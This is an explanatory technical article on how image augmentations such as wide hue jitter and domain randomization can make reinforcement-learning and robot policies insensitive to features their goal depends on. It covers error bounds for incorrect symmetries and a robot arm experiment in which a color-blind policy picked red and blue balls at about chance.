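# Augmentations That Erase Task-Relevant Features in Reward and Policy Learning

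## Image transforms and the assumptions they carry

Data augmentation randomly alters a learning system's training inputs, usually while keeping the target output the same. In visual reinforcement learning and robot learning, the inputs are camera images or rendered frames, and the alterations include shifting colors, cropping, mirroring and swapping textures. A system trained this way tends to give the same output despite these changes, which helps it cope with new lighting or backgrounds. Designers who use augmentation assume that the altered feature is irrelevant to what the agent should do. If they are wrong, the agent loses sensitivity to something its goal depends on.

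Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, give a clear example from a real robot arm. Two balls of the same shape, one red and one blue, lay in front of the arm, and a written instruction told the robot which to pick up. The controller was SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs actions. To test a common defense against colored spotlights, the team fine-tuned one copy on 240 demonstrations, randomly recoloring the images but leaving the recorded arm movements unchanged. Hue could shift by up to 180 degrees in either direction, which covers the whole color wheel, and saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness also varied. Under ordinary lighting, this copy succeeded in 48.8% of 80 trials, compared with 78.8% for a copy trained on the original images.

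The errors are more informative than the success rates. The reported percentages work out to 37 wrong-ball grasps among the recolored copy's 41 failures, and 2 among the other copy's 17. The recolored copy therefore took the right ball 39 times and the wrong one 37 times, about what choosing at random would produce. A hue shift moves both balls around the color wheel together, so the network could in principle still have told them apart by comparing their hues, but it evidently did not.

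The range was extreme compared with the training software's default hue shift of 18 degrees either way. Recent robot recipes stay near that default. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) shifts hue by up to 11 degrees in its normal recipe and 36 in its strongest, while *One View, One Action* (2026) varies brightness, contrast and saturation but lists no hue shift.

### Policies, values and rewards

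A policy maps an agent's observations to its actions. It is often written π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s. In imitation learning, the agent learns its policy from demonstrations. The simplest version, behavioral cloning, trains the policy to make the demonstrated actions as likely as possible. *A Study on Enhancing the Generalization Ability of Visuomotor Policies* (2025) uses behavioral cloning for robot manipulation.

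In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward r after each step and adjusts its policy to increase the total, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1. Most of the algorithms discussed here also learn a value function. V(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from state s onward, and Q(s,a) is the same quantity if the agent first takes action a. Methods that learn both a policy and a value function are called actor-critic methods, and the policy is the actor. Two of them recur below. Soft actor-critic (SAC) reuses stored experience, while proximal policy optimization (PPO) learns from fresh experience.

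When designers can't write the reward as a formula, they train a reward model, a learned function that scores states or behavior. It takes images as input, as a policy does, so they can augment its training data in the same way.

### Invariance, equivariance and randomized simulators

A function is invariant to a transform if applying the transform to the input leaves the output the same. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) gives the standard formal statement for transforms that one can combine and undo. The orbit of an input is the set of inputs the transforms can turn it into, and an invariant function is constant on each orbit. For hue shifts, the orbit of a photograph is the same scene in every tint. Crops cannot be undone, so the term "orbit" applies to them only loosely.

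Equivariance means that the output changes in a matching way: mirror the image, and the correct steering command mirrors too. *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025) covers both cases with a single training loss,

$$\mathbb{E}_{g}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(\Phi(g\,x),\; g\,y)\big],$$

where Φ is the network, ℓ the error measure and g a random transform acting on both the input x and the label y. If g leaves every label alone, the loss trains invariance. If g changes the label along with the input, it trains equivariance. Much of the trouble in later sections comes from designers who left the label alone when they should have changed it, or who should not have applied the transform. The result is a harmful invariance, an invariance to a feature on which the correct action or reward depends.

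Domain randomization has a similar effect, but the designer randomly varies a simulator's textures, colors, lighting or physics during training, before the simulator renders each image. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained detectors to locate geometric objects on a table using only simulated images. Every object, the table, the floor and the robot got a random color, gradient or checker pattern. The detectors then located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. A detector trained this way has access only to an object's size and shape, never its color, as the team noted, but size and shape are enough to find a cone among prisms.

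*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) treats each image as the product of a relevant factor x, such as an object's pose, and an irrelevant factor e, such as its texture. Training over random values of e pushes the network toward predictions that ignore e, provided the label is independent of e. In a simulator, the designer has a chance to notice when this assumption fails, because they can recompute the label after changing e, whereas an augmented photograph keeps the label of the original.

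### Three places where a transform enters training

Three papers from 2020 set the pattern for using image transforms in visual reinforcement learning, and each applies the transform at a different point. Below, f(s,ν) is the transformed version of state s, and ν is the random setting, such as the shift in pixels or the hue change in degrees.

**Replacing the input.** Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, proposed a method called RAD that swaps each image in a training batch for a transformed copy and leaves the loss as it was. They tried ten transforms, among them crops, flips, rotations, grayscale and color jitter (random changes to an image's hue, saturation, brightness and contrast). For the critic in SAC, the loss becomes

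$$\min_Q\; \mathbb{E}\big[\big(Q(f(s,\nu),a) - r - \gamma V(f(s',\nu'))\big)^2\big],$$

with s′ the next state. The action a and reward r still come from the original scene. Every version of s therefore arrives with the same a and r, and the loss is smallest when the critic assigns all versions the same value. No term compares two versions directly; the pressure comes entirely from the shared label. Behavioral cloning with augmented images has the same structure, with the demonstrated action as the shared label, and this is how the recolored ball-picker came to treat tints alike.

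**Averaging value estimates.** The second method, DrQ, comes from Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*. It draws K transformed copies of the next state to compute a target y, then fits M transformed copies of the current state to that one target:

$$\min_Q\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(Q(f(s,\nu_m),a)-y\big)^2,\qquad y=r+\gamma\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}Q(f(s',\nu'_k),a'_k).$$

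Each a′ is an action the policy picks for that copy. With K = M = 1, the procedure reduces to RAD, apart from the choice of transform and settings. The main experiments used K = M = 2. The procedure averages several estimates of the same value because the average is less noisy than a single estimate. But if the transform changes a situation's value, the average blends the values of different situations, and the target may be right for none of them.

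**Penalizing change.** Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, began from a fault in the first approach. PPO learns from actions that a slightly older policy chose, and corrects for the age difference by weighting each action with the ratio π(a|s)/π_old(a|s). If the designer transforms the stored images, the top of the ratio becomes π(a|f(s,ν)) while the bottom still refers to the original image. The ratio can then be arbitrarily large even when the policy has not changed. Their method, DrAC, keeps original images in the PPO objective and adds two penalties:

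$$\max_{\pi,V}\; J_{\mathrm{PPO}}-\alpha\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|f(s,\nu))\big)+\big(V(s)-V(f(s,\nu))\big)^2\Big].$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The loss explicitly penalizes differences between the two distributions, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If reward depends on color, the PPO term can push the policy to respond differently to differently colored scenes while the penalty pushes it to respond the same way, and the outcome depends partly on α. Under plain replacement, where every training image is transformed, there are no untransformed images to counteract the push toward equal responses.

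*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (Hansen and Wang, 2020) presents a method closely related to DrAC, but moves the penalty to the internal features that the policy takes as input. The method uses only images without the strong transforms for reinforcement learning, and a separate loss trains the network's features for a transformed image to predict those for the original.

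It is still unclear where augmentation should be applied when training large robot models. Grooten and Vanschoren (2026), in *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*, used PPO to continue training two pretrained VLAs. Augmenting only the critic's images, by blending in random photographs, raised one model's average success under visual changes from 73.9% to 81.7%. Whenever the actor received the blended images, success fell to nearly zero. They suspect that PPO was clipping too many of its updates. If so, the collapse was a failure of optimization rather than the loss of a needed feature by a policy that had trained well, though the two can produce the same success rates.

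### Why designers augment at all

Image augmentation was originally justified as a way to reduce overfitting. An agent that learns from a few hundred episodes of its own experience sees a narrow set of images, and a large network can memorize their incidental details. Kostrikov and colleagues trained SAC from pixels with image encoders of 220,000 to 2.4 million parameters and found that the larger encoders did worse. Randomly shifting the images by a few pixels nearly eliminated the difference.

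The early gains from augmentation were large. On Walker Walk, a simulated task in which a two-legged figure learns to walk, Laskin and colleagues reported a score of 918 for SAC with augmentation and 42 without it, both after 500,000 simulator steps. An agent with direct access to joint positions and velocities scored 948, so augmentation closed almost all of the gap caused by learning from pixels. On a set of 26 Atari games with little training time, Kostrikov and colleagues raised the median score from 0.058 to 0.268, on a scale where 1 is human performance. Neither benchmark marks the frontier now, but the motive for using augmentation remains. *REKI* (2026), which describes a current robot policy, reports that when the camera viewpoint changes, the success rate falls by more than 20 percentage points if either image augmentation or random dropping of camera views is switched off.

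Even in 2020 the benefit depended on the transform. On BigFish, a video game with 200 training levels, random crops raised the PPO agent's test score from 4.3 to 6.7, while color jitter lowered it to 1.5. That drop alone does not establish that agents need color to play BigFish, because these agents were trained by plain replacement, whose objective Raileanu and colleagues showed to be unsound for PPO. In three other games, plain replacement with grayscale and random-filter transforms did much worse than no augmentation, while DrAC with the same transforms matched or beat the unaugmented agent.

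### The condition that makes a transform safe

Kostrikov and colleagues gave the underlying assumption a name and an equation. A transform f is optimality-invariant for a task if

$$Q(s,a)=Q(f(s,\nu),a)\quad\text{for all } s,\ a \text{ and } \nu.$$

The assumption is that every action has the same value in the transformed scene as in the original. Raileanu and colleagues use two corresponding conditions, one for the state-value function V and one for the policy.

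In the two-ball example, suppose the red ball is on the left and the instruction is to pick up red. Shifting the hue by 240 degrees makes the left ball look blue. The equation requires reaching left to have the same value as before. But if the left ball were really blue, reaching left would earn no reward, so the hue shift is not optimality-invariant for this task.

None of the three algorithms would have detected this, because the equation is an assumption about the task, supplied by whoever picks the transform. Kostrikov and colleagues acknowledged that flips and rotations, which preserve the label in object recognition, would not preserve the reward in many reinforcement learning tasks. They compared the scores from shifts, cutouts, flips, rotations and brightness changes, and kept shifts. Such a comparison is decent indirect evidence about the benchmark tested, but little evidence about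 other tasks.

The equation can describe either the true values, which the task fixes, or the network's estimates, which training shapes. Augmentation pushes the estimates toward equality whether or not the true values are equal, though the estimates don't become exactly equal. *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2021) compared the value estimates of fully trained DrQ agents before and after transforming the image. The estimates changed slightly even under the shifts the agents had trained on, and a great deal under random filters and blended-in photographs.

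Optimality invariance is a strict condition, and many popular transforms are not chosen to meet it. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) also describe a second rationale, which they call prior-based diversity. The designer predicts what will differ between training and deployment, such as background color, and varies that feature heavily so that the agent learns to ignore it. Ma and colleagues note that this can make value estimates noisier and training less stable. Another problem is that a feature expected to vary may still be relevant to the task. For example, the color of objects on a table may differ from one kitchen to the next, but a robot may still need to use color to fetch the red cup.

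Their formal framework largely excludes that possibility because it divides the world into a state, which matters for decisions, and a context, which by definition does not. This division is a designer prior, an assumption about the task that the designer builds into training before seeing data. For a simulated driving task, Ma and colleagues list as context the style of the buildings, the color of the car and the number of people walking at the side of the road. The first two seem safe to ignore, but many drivers would slow down for people walking near the road.

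Even if a designer correctly separates task-relevant features from irrelevant ones, an image transform can alter both because it acts on pixels. Color jitter meant for the background also recolors the ball. Some designers consider these side effects when choosing transforms. *RePercENT* (2026), a system that learns from images paired with text, uses flips, blur and noise but omits hue and saturation jitter because color can be essential to figurative language.

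## How a transform destroys information the goal needs

Optimality invariance separates safe transforms from unsafe ones, but it doesn't measure how much harm an unsafe one does. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) derives the size of that harm for networks whose architecture forces them to respect a symmetry. Augmentation pushes an ordinary network toward the same constraint without fully enforcing it, so the forced case is simpler to start with.

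### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance

Let f be the task's true function, which gives the right output for every input, and let p(x) be the probability density of input x. The network is equivariant to a group G, a set of transforms that one can combine and undo. Take an input x that occurs in the task and a transform g in G. Wang and colleagues distinguish three cases and illustrate them with a digit classifier that ignores 180-degree rotations.

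| Type | Does the transformed input occur in the task? | Does the true output change as the network assumes? | Digit turned by 180° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes, p(gx) > 0 | Yes, f(gx) = g f(x) | 0 stays a 0 |
| Incorrect | Yes, p(gx) > 0 | No, f(gx) ≠ g f(x) | 6 becomes a 9 |
| Extrinsic | No, p(gx) = 0 | There is no true output to compare | 4 becomes a shape that is no digit |

For an invariant network, g f(x) equals f(x). The definitions apply to each input-transform pair because one task can mix all three types, as the digit task does.

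Extrinsic equivariance can make learning harder, even though the transformed inputs never occur in the task. Wang and colleagues trained a robot policy to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. The two sides of the workspace had different sets of gray shades, so a mirrored scene never occurred. A policy with built-in mirror symmetry could tell left from right only by learning the pattern of shades. It succeeded in 71.5% of tests, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary convolutional network. In other tasks, extrinsic equivariance improves learning, so knowing that a transform is extrinsic is not enough to tell whether it is safe.

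### How much error an incorrect symmetry forces

An invariant network gives one output for a whole orbit, so if the orbit contains inputs with different correct labels, the network must get some of them wrong. Its best choice is the label with the most probability behind it, which may be less than half. Wang and colleagues call the remaining probability the total dissent of the orbit:

$$k(Gx)=\min_{y}\int_{Gx}p(z)\,\mathbb{1}[f(z)\neq y]\,dz.$$

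Here Gx is the orbit of x, and the indicator 𝟙 equals 1 where the true label differs from y and 0 elsewhere. Adding up the dissent over all orbits gives a lower bound on the classification error of any invariant network h:

$$\mathrm{err}(h)\;\ge\;\int_{F}k(Gx)\,dx,$$

where F contains one representative of each orbit. The bound is tight, because a flexible enough network can reach it by outputting the best label for each orbit.

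The paper's smallest example has four inputs and one transform, which swaps x₀ with x₁ and x₂ with x₃, making two orbits. The inputs x₀ and x₁ have different labels and occur with probability 0.3 and 0.4. The inputs x₂ and x₃ share a label and together have probability 0.3. An invariant classifier must give x₀ and x₁ the same label. Choosing x₀'s label gives an error of 0.4 and choosing x₁'s gives 0.3, so the first orbit's dissent is the smaller value, 0.3. The second orbit's dissent is zero. The lower bound on error is therefore 0.3, so no invariant classifier can be right more than 70% of the time.

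More data does not lower the bound, because p is the task's distribution and the formula does not depend on the number of training examples. A larger training set only helps the network identify the best label for each orbit more reliably. A designer can lower the bound only by changing the problem, either by restricting the transforms so that conflicting inputs fall into different orbits or by supplying an input that the transform does not change.

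This is consistent with the theory that explains why augmentation works. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues, 2020) shows that averaging the loss over an orbit gives a less noisy estimate of the true error without biasing it, provided that a transformed input with its old label is exactly as likely as the original pair. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019) relies on an approximate version of the same assumption. An incorrect symmetry violates this assumption, so the guarantee no longer holds.

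Trained networks come close to the bound when the designer knows the data distribution. On an artificial task where Wang and colleagues controlled the proportion of conflicting labels, test error stayed within three percentage points of the theoretical value. For printed digits, they calculated a minimum error of 10% for a network invariant to quarter turns and flips, because it should be unable to tell a 6 from a 9. The measured error was lower, at 7.5%. They suspect that a rotated 9 differs slightly from a 6 in some fonts, in which case the two digits were not fully in one orbit. The invariant network still recognized only 63% of the 6s, compared with 95% for an ordinary network. The bound is harder to calculate for camera images, because nobody has a formula for the probability density of real scenes such as kitchens.

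Robot actions are often continuous, so the regression version matters as much. With squared error, the best single output for an orbit is the average of the correct outputs, and what remains is their variance:

$$\mathrm{err}(h)\;\ge\;\int_{F}p(Gx)\,\mathbb{V}_{Gx}[f]\,dx,$$

where p(Gx) is the total probability of the orbit and 𝕍 is the variance of f over it. Suppose an arm should move 10 cm left for one color and 10 cm right for another, and the two colors are equally common members of one orbit. The average is no movement at all, with a variance of 100 cm². A classifier in this position would be right half the time, but the averaging policy is never right. A policy that samples from a distribution of movements can avoid the useless midpoint, though it still has to guess the direction.

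An equivariant network has a similar bound. Its output can change across the orbit in the prescribed way, so the bound uses the variance left after undoing that change. This simple form requires output transforms that preserve lengths, as rotations and reflections do. Wang and colleagues fitted networks to 100 random functions that lacked the assumed symmetry, and the average errors were 1.002 times the bound for invariant networks and 1.001 times for equivariant ones.

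### Hue rotation: one light, then two balls

Image software commonly represents hue as an angle, with red at 0 degrees, green at 120, cyan at 180 and blue at 240. *The Shape of Events* (2026) illustrates the orbit under hue rotation with one photograph shown at twelve hue shifts, 30 degrees apart.

In a hypothetical task, a signal has a single light that is red or green with equal probability. Each color requires a different action, and the two colors have the same saturation and brightness. If nothing else in the image has a hue, rotating hue over the full circle puts the red and green images in the same orbit. The total dissent is 0.5, so no invariant policy is right more than 50% of the time.

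Training on augmented images produces the same result in an ordinary network. After a uniformly random hue shift, a light of any given hue is equally likely to have started out red or green. The training images then contain no evidence about the right action, so the loss is smallest when the network gives each action a probability of one half.

*On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (Berman, Ginesin et al., 2025) extends the bounds above to calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. It finds that a mismatched symmetry can worsen calibration, and that errors caused by a model's own limitation can be wrongly attributed to randomness in the data. A hue-blind network would treat the right action at the signal as random, although the light fully determines it.

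With two colored objects in view, the outcome depends on the angle between their hues. Suppose the instruction is to pick up red, with a red ball on the left and a cyan ball on the right. Rotating the whole image's hue by 180 degrees swaps the balls' colors, which produces another ordinary scene from the task but requires the opposite reach. The two scenes share an orbit, so if they are equally common, the policy must again guess which way to reach.

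Rotating the hues cannot swap the colors of a red ball and a blue ball. The right ball's hue is 240 degrees ahead of the left ball's when red is on the left, and 120 degrees ahead when blue is on the left. A rotation adds the same angle to both hues, so the gap doesn't change. A policy could therefore ignore absolute hue and still find the red ball from the gap. In general, a rotation can swap two hues only if they are opposite, because doubling the angle between them must give a full circle.

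This escape can fail if the data also includes green balls, which makes a scene with only red and blue balls ambiguous. Rotating the hues by 120 degrees in a scene with red on the left and blue on the right makes the left ball green and the right ball red. The instruction to pick up red then calls for a reach to the right instead of the left.

The network can also infer the hue shift from objects of known color. If the robot's gripper is always yellow, the network can measure how far the gripper's hue has moved and subtract that angle from the other hues in the image. This would recover the original color of even the single signal light. A white table or a gray gripper would not help, because colors without saturation have no hue to rotate.

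The analysis so far concerns the best function available, but training may produce a worse one, as it did when Watanabe and colleagues' policy, trained with recolored images, confused red with blue. One plausible reason is that ignoring hue is much easier to learn than comparing two hues, and it already gives a fairly low loss on images where position and shape predict most of the movement.

### Exact and approximate invariance

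A function that is exactly invariant to small hue shifts on every possible image is invariant to all hue shifts. Suppose its output stays the same after any shift of up to 10 degrees. Twelve 10-degree shifts turn a red light green, and none of them changes the output, so the function gives the same output for the red light and the green one.

Augmentation imposes a weaker constraint, because it compares outputs only on altered versions of the training images. *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks* (2020) uses the digit 6 as an illustration. A network trained on 6s rotated by up to 45 degrees becomes approximately invariant over that range, but the training does not require invariance to the larger rotations that turn a 6 into a 9.

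The range therefore matters a great deal, and we can calculate the thresholds for the signal light. Suppose each hue shift is drawn uniformly between −θ and +θ degrees.

- Below 60 degrees, recolored red lights never overlap with recolored green ones.
- Between 60 and 120 degrees, some of the hues in between become ambiguous, but an unaltered red light still cannot be a recolored green one.
- From 120 degrees upward, it can be, and the evidence is exactly balanced.

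The common default hue shift of 18 degrees is far too small to make red and green indistinguishable, but it could erase the difference between two shades of orange 15 degrees apart. These thresholds apply to a perfect learner. A real network gives similar outputs for similar hues, so it probably starts to blur colors at smaller shifts.

The effect also depends on how often the designer applies the transform. Suppose the designer recolors a random 80% of the images, choosing at random among twelve hues 30 degrees apart. Four-fifths of the red lights in the training set were then red originally. A network that fit this data perfectly would give the correct action a probability of 0.8 on an unaltered image, so it would always be right if it chose the more likely action. If the designer recolors every image, that probability drops to 0.5.

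Lyle and colleagues point out that augmentation minimizes an average loss rather than seeking an invariant function, and that the learned function usually isn't invariant. They prove an exception for linear models with a convex loss, under suitable conditions on the transforms. In their experiments, learned invariance also failed on inputs outside the training distribution. A designer can guarantee invariance by averaging the network's output over every transform in the group, or by building the symmetry into the layers.

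Symmetry learned through augmentation is approximate. In *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested a network trained on randomly rotated examples to predict the energy of groups of atoms and the forces on them. They rotated each input to different orientations, rotated the predictions back and measured the remaining spread. The median ratio of this spread to the prediction error was 10% for energy and 31% for forces. In image classification, *SEIS* (2026) reports that augmentation raised an invariance score in a network's deepest layer from about 0.28 to 0.41, well short of complete invariance.

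Built-in symmetry, by contrast, is preserved through training. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) reports that on 48 block-pushing tasks, a symmetric model paired with a matching planner had the same error in unfamiliar orientations as in familiar ones, up to rounding, while an ordinary model did worse in the unfamiliar ones.

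If a symmetry is harmful, it is better for the network to learn it approximately than to have it built in, because the network may then retain a weak response to the feature that later training can strengthen. A built-in symmetry leaves no such response. But the outcome of approximate learning is harder to predict, since it depends on the range and frequency of the transform, the other cues in the image and how long training lasts.

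### How a local error spreads through value estimates

In the examples so far, each mistake affects only the input that caused it. In reinforcement learning, mistakes also spread to earlier states, because an agent learns the value of a state partly from its own estimate of the next state's value.

Suppose an agent reaches a fork where two corridors lead to two doors. Opening the red door earns a reward of 1, and opening the green door earns nothing. A hue-invariant critic trained on both doors equally often assigns each a value of 0.5. That value propagates backward with a discount of 0.99 per step, so at the fork, ten steps earlier, both corridors have an estimated value of about 0.45, when their true values are about 0.90 and 0. These estimates give the agent no reason to prefer either corridor. Ignoring color at the doors therefore leads to bad choices at the fork, even though nothing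 colored is in view there and the corridors may look quite different from each other.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, analyzed this spread for agents with built-in symmetry. If an environment's rewards and dynamics are truly symmetric, the best values satisfy Q(gs, ga) = Q(s, a), as Nguyen, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, also set out. Optimality invariance is the special case where the transform leaves the action alone. When the environment is not quite symmetric, Chang and colleagues compare it with an artificial version whose rewards and transition probabilities are averages over the group. For each state and action, ε_R is the gap between true and averaged reward, and ε_P is the gap between true and averaged transition probabilities,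 on a scale from 0 to 1. A single update of the value estimate is then wrong by at most

$$\delta(s,a)=\varepsilon_R(s,a)+2\gamma V_{\max}\,\varepsilon_P(s,a),$$

where V_max is the largest possible value. Repeated updates can compound the error, but only so far:

$$\max_{s,a}\big|Q^*_{\text{true}}(s,a)-Q^*_{\text{averaged}}(s,a)\big|\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{s,a}\delta(s,a).$$

The factor 1/(1−γ) is the sum 1 + γ + γ² + …, which corresponds to making the largest possible error at every step. With γ = 0.99, it equals 100.

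Unlike the bounds of Wang and colleagues, which are lower limits, this is an upper limit, and it can be very loose. In the corridor example, the reward gap is 0.5, so the formula allows a value error of up to 50, but the real error is never more than 0.5 because the agent opens a door only once. The limit is closer to the real error when the agent repeatedly encounters the feature it ignores.

The main demonstration uses a 15 by 15 grid, where an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step. The agent observes its own position and the goal's, and its network is built on the assumption that rotating both by a quarter turn changes only the direction of the best move. That is true on an empty grid. Chang and colleagues then added up to 40 fixed obstacles, which don't rotate with the agent and goal. As the number of obstacles grew, the strictly symmetric agent's performance fell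 much faster than an ordinary agent's. To visualize the cause, they rotated the goal while keeping the obstacles in place and compared the best possible values before and after. The largest differences were where obstacles overlapped with their own rotated positions, and smaller ones spread into the open cells around them. A symmetric agent also chose wrong moves in some of these places.

The proposed remedy uses the symmetry only where it holds. The agent trains two predictors of what happens next, one symmetric and one unconstrained. Their predictions can match where the symmetry holds, but they diverge where it fails because the symmetric predictor can represent only an average. A gating network learns to recognize state-action pairs with unusually large disagreement and routes them to an unconstrained critic, while a symmetric critic handles the rest. If the gate identified every violation,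 the bound on the value error would be zero.

The gated agent performed well at every obstacle count. On a simulated UR5e robot arm that had to reach a given position and orientation, strictly symmetric agents became unstable or collapsed, and the gated agent had the best returns. Strictly symmetric agents still performed best on a swimming task where the symmetry was nearly exact.

The method needs extra computation and a rough guess at how common the violations are, which is used to set the disagreement threshold. Where asymmetry is everywhere, as with gravity, it mostly falls back on the unconstrained networks. A designer worried about color would need it to work on camera images, which Chang and colleagues leave to future work; their agents received positions and joint angles. A predictor of the next state alone also cannot detect a feature, such as a color, that matters only to the reward.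 For a version of the grid where some obstacles became passable at a penalty of 0.5, Chang and colleagues had to train the predictors to estimate reward as well.

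## Color jitter and randomized textures

In theory, a wide enough hue shift leaves a policy unable to tell one color from another. The ball-picking experiment by Watanabe and colleagues shows how much of that loss occurs in practice, because two of the SmolVLA copies they trained differed only in the hue setting. One was trained on hues from the whole color wheel, and the other on images with unchanged hues. For both, saturation varied by a factor of 0 to 4, brightness by 0.2 to 3, contrast by 0.8 to 1.2 and sharpness by 0.5 to 1.5. A third copy, the baseline, was trained on the original images.

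The team started from the defaults of LeRobot, an open-source software package for robot learning, which are a hue shift of 18 degrees, a saturation range of 0.5 to 1.5 and a brightness range of 0.8 to 1.2. They widened all three as far as they could without turning images completely white or black, so the experiment tests color jitter near its strongest, with hue shifts far beyond the default.

### A benchmark that hardly needs color

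The first tests ran 500 simulated episodes in each of three groups of tasks from LIBERO, a widely used set of tabletop tasks for robot arms. Under ordinary lighting, training on recolored images made little difference in two groups and lowered success by eight points in the third. Under altered lighting, the baseline's success fell to zero in every group, while the policies trained on recolored images stayed within 3.4 points of their ordinary scores. On these results alone, wide recoloring appears to protect against lighting changes with little loss of success under ordinary lighting.

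Next, the team converted the camera images to grayscale at test time. The success rates, in percent, were as follows.

| Task group | Training images | Tested in color | Tested in gray |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | Original | 81.2 | 0.0 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | Recolored | 79.4 | 80.1 |
| LIBERO-Object | Original | 89.4 | 10.0 |
| LIBERO-Object | Recolored | 89.8 | 90.5 |
| LIBERO-10 | Original | 58.4 | 0.0 |
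| LIBERO-10 | Recolored | 50.2 | 47.8 |

The recolored copies did about as well in gray as in color, so a policy can complete most of these tasks without color. The baseline's collapse does not contradict this, because its fine-tuning contained no gray images, and networks often fail on unfamiliar inputs whether or not the missing feature matters. Watanabe and colleagues point out that standard benchmarks rarely require a robot to choose between identical shapes by color alone. A policy can therefore become color-blind and keep its LIBERO score.

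The gray test also doesn't show whether the recolored copies ignored color. A saturation factor of 0 turns an image gray, and about one in twenty of their training images had a factor below 0.2, so they had already trained on some nearly gray images. Their success in gray shows that they could work without color, but they might still have used it when it was available. A copy trained with the same saturation range but a fixed hue could plausibly pass the gray test and still tell red from blue, but the published comparison doesn't include one. To find out whether a policy ignores color, the team needed a task that depends on it.

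### One ball, then two

The real arm was tested on one task of each kind. The first was to put a single red ball into a black bin, after training on 50 demonstrations. The second was the two-ball task. Its demonstrations covered every arrangement of the balls on four starting positions, so a ball's position could not be used to predict its color. The team also tested π0.5, a larger VLA. Each one-ball figure below comes from 40 trials, and each two-ball figure from 80.

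| Model | Training images | One ball, ordinary light | One ball, altered light | Two balls, ordinary light | Two balls, altered light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | Original | 67.5% | 0.0% | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| SmolVLA | Recolored, any hue | 77.5% | 67.5% | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| SmolVLA | Recolored, hue fixed | 85.0% | 67.5% | 95.0% | 88.8% |
| π0.5 | Original | 77.5% | 25.0% | 47.5% | 18.8% |
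| π0.5 | Recolored, any hue | 77.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% | 47.5% |
| π0.5 | Recolored, hue fixed | 80.0% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 55.0% |

Training with random hues did not visibly harm SmolVLA on the task with one ball, so a laboratory that ran only this task would probably have adopted them. With two balls, the copy trained on random hues performed close to chance, and in 90.2% of its failures it grasped the wrong ball. The copy trained on fixed hues failed 4 times in 80 trials and never grasped the wrong ball.

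Fixing the hue did not reduce tolerance to changes in lighting. With one ball and altered light, the two recolored copies had the same success rate. This is a little surprising, because colored light changes the apparent hue of objects, and hue is usually randomized for that reason. The cameras' automatic white balance was on and may have removed part of the tint. With two balls and altered light, the fixed-hue copy led by 51 points, so random hues did badly even in the conditions they were meant to prepare the policy for.

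The damage seems to be in the part of the network that produces movements. The team froze SmolVLA's image encoder during training, so it produced the same features for a given photograph before and after. If those features distinguished red from blue before training, they still did afterward, and the rest of the network had learned to ignore the difference. Retraining that part on ordinary images might then restore its use of color, though the study did not try this.

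Random hues also break the link between colors and words. Recoloring changed the images but not the instructions, so an instruction naming the red ball came with a green, purple or blue target far more often than a red one. The network may therefore have learned to ignore the color word as well as the color. The success rates don't show whether it ignored the color, the word or both, since a policy that sees the colors but ignores the word also picks the wrong ball half the time.

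### Which setting did the damage

An appendix reports ablations, training runs that change one ingredient at a time. All of them kept hue fixed and used the two-ball task, with 40 trials per condition. Holding brightness constant as well reduced success from 95.0% to 67.5% in ordinary light and from 88.8% to 60.0% in altered light. Holding saturation constant made almost no difference, with success rates of 92.5% in ordinary light and 87.5% in altered light. Using the default ranges for saturation and brightness gave 82.5% in ordinary light but only 45.0% in altered light.

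None of these variants took the wrong ball under ordinary lighting, which is good evidence that the hue shifts caused the confusion. Most of the tolerance to lighting seems to come from wide changes in brightness. Holding sharpness constant lowered success in altered light to 62.5%, which is harder to explain because sharpness has no obvious connection with lighting. Differences between training runs may account for some of the smaller gaps, since the team's confidence intervals reflect only the number of trials.

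The study's ablations compare a hue shift of 0 degrees with one of 180 and include nothing in between. They identify hue as the cause but don't show how wide a shift has to be before a real policy starts to confuse red with blue, which matters to anyone choosing a setting.

A harder test replaced the blue ball with a pink object. The fixed-hue copy succeeded in 82.5% of 40 trials, compared with 65.0% for the baseline and 50.0% for the copy trained on random hues. Red and pink have similar hues and differ mainly in saturation and brightness. The fixed-hue recipe varies both heavily, which could have erased this distinction, just as random hues erased the one between red and blue. The lead over the baseline, 33 successes to 26, could be chance, but there is no sign that the recipe did harm.

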